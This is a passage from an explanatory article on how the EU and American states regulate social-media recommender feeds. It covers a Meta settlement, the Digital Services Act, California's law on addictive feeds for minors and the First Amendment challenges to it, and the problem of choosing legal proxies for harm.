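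The payments alone give Meta little reason to change how it ranks content, since it owes the guaranteed part whatever its algorithm does. The threat of further suits may give it a stronger reason. The settlement leaves claims by individuals and school districts in place, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's attempt to stop the losses from such suits would fail.

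### Europe's rules on ranking

The European Union regulates recommender systems directly, mainly through the Digital Services Act. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some matter more than others. It doesn't require them to publish the weights or the metrics they use to decide which changes to launch, so a reader still can't tell whether a platform has ever kept a change that lost money in a test.

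Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The rule protects privacy more than it restrains commercial interest, because the video shop with three films could put its highest-margin film at the top of everyone's screen without using any personal data.

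Defaults also affect whether users benefit from a legal right to choose their feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen the one without profiling. The court ordered Meta to respect the choice. Users who have to repeat their choice each time they open an app will usually end up with the provider's default, even though they have the right to refuse it.

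The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create, reduce them, and pay for a yearly independent audit, which they publish with confidential parts removed. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok under these rules. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how these affect users' wellbeing. It suggested that TikTok might have to change the recommender system itself, which the American settlement doesn't require of Meta. TikTok rejected the findings, which are accusations it may answer, not a ruling that it broke the law.

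Fines under the act can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with Meta's 2025 revenue, the maximum is $12 billion, about as much as the guaranteed part of the settlement. The Commission can fine a company again if the conduct continues, which gives a fine some influence on its future decisions.

A separate law, the Digital Markets Act, forbids the largest platforms ("gatekeepers") from self-preferencing. In March 2025 the Commission told Google that, in its preliminary view, Google Search did this. Of these rules, the ban comes closest to limiting the provider preference itself, but it covers only one form of it. A shop may still favour the products that earn it the highest margin, provided it treats its own brands and other brands alike. The ban is also hard to enforce against a signal like the small-box variable, which contains no reference to the owner's products but may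 happen to favour them.

### American states and feeds for minors

Some American states have gone further for children. In 2024 New York and California passed laws against giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general completes the rules, which she published in draft in September 2025.

California's newer law, Assembly Bill 1709, bars addictive feeds for users under 16, along with autoplay and any other features the attorney general adds. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it. According to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026), the law defines an addictive feed as one that uses information associated with the user or their device to select or order users' posts. Under-16s can keep their accounts if the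 platform leaves out these features.

Google, Meta and TikTok each sued on 4 November, and no court had ruled by 6 November. Meta had agreed in August to offer teenagers a non-personalised feed, but it sued rather than make one compulsory for under-16s. Companies have principled reasons to resist a mandate, but a compulsory feed could also reduce viewing far more than an optional one that few people choose.

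### Is a ranking speech?

The companies argue that the California law violates the First Amendment by interfering with how they select and present content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts as expression, but left open whether that applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. A platform that ranks abusive posts lower because it disapproves of them is clearly expressing a view, but it's much harder to say what view it expresses when it ranks posts using a weighted prediction of viewing time.

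So far, courts have ruled on the provisions of such laws separately. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block the feed rules in California's 2024 law as a whole, leaving individual platforms room to challenge them, but it blocked a rule about like counts. Meta has since agreed in a settlement to hide like counts from teenagers. Because the company consents to a settlement, it can include terms that a legislature might not be able to impose.

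The companies also cite Section 230, which protects them from liability for content that others provide, but they weaken that defence when they argue that their rankings are their own speech. In 2024 another federal appeals court reasoned this way when it let part of a lawsuit over TikTok's recommendations proceed.

### Evasion

Teenagers can enter a false birth date, borrow an adult's account or persuade a parent to lift the limit. Meta has a year to set up checks that distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults, and must meet accuracy thresholds. Stricter checks may require adults to hand over more personal information to prove their age.

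A limit can still help even if some teenagers evade it. If a third of them got round the night block, the other two-thirds would still be off the app at two in the morning, and the rest would have less reason to stay up. Moving to another service is a more serious problem, because teenagers may spend the same time on TikTok instead of Instagram and be no better off. A statute that covers every large platform deals with this better than an agreement with one of them. In *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*, Aaro (2026) reported that nearly every state attorney general has since urged Congress to legislate.

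### Writing a proxy into law

Legislators have to choose proxies too, because officials must be able to check whether a rule is being followed. For example, Meta agreed to block filters that imitate cosmetic procedures or heavy makeup, and the states then had to tell it which filters counted. NPR's *When a teen posts a selfie, how much filter is 'too much'* (2026) quotes Mia Lerner, a 17-year-old campaigner who said beauty filters had contributed to her eating disorder. She finds slight edits, which remain legal, harder to dismiss than obvious ones.

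Time limits restrict long visits even when they are worthwhile. A non-personalised feed may be worse in other ways. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, showed people a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources. Google argues that personalised recommendations help young viewers find videos suitable for their age.

Taken literally, California's definition would bar a feed that ranks posts by what a particular 15-year-old says she wants to see, because her survey answers are information about her, but it would seem to allow a feed that shows every 15-year-old the videos with the longest average watch time. A provider could comply and still rank entirely by engagement, and users with unusual tastes would lose the most.

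A legislature may take years to replace a bad proxy that an engineer could replace after the next test. The European approach avoids part of this problem by requiring the largest platforms to identify and reduce the harm themselves, while auditors and regulators check their work. But each platform then chooses how to measure the harm, and it has reason to prefer a measure that its current ranking already passes.
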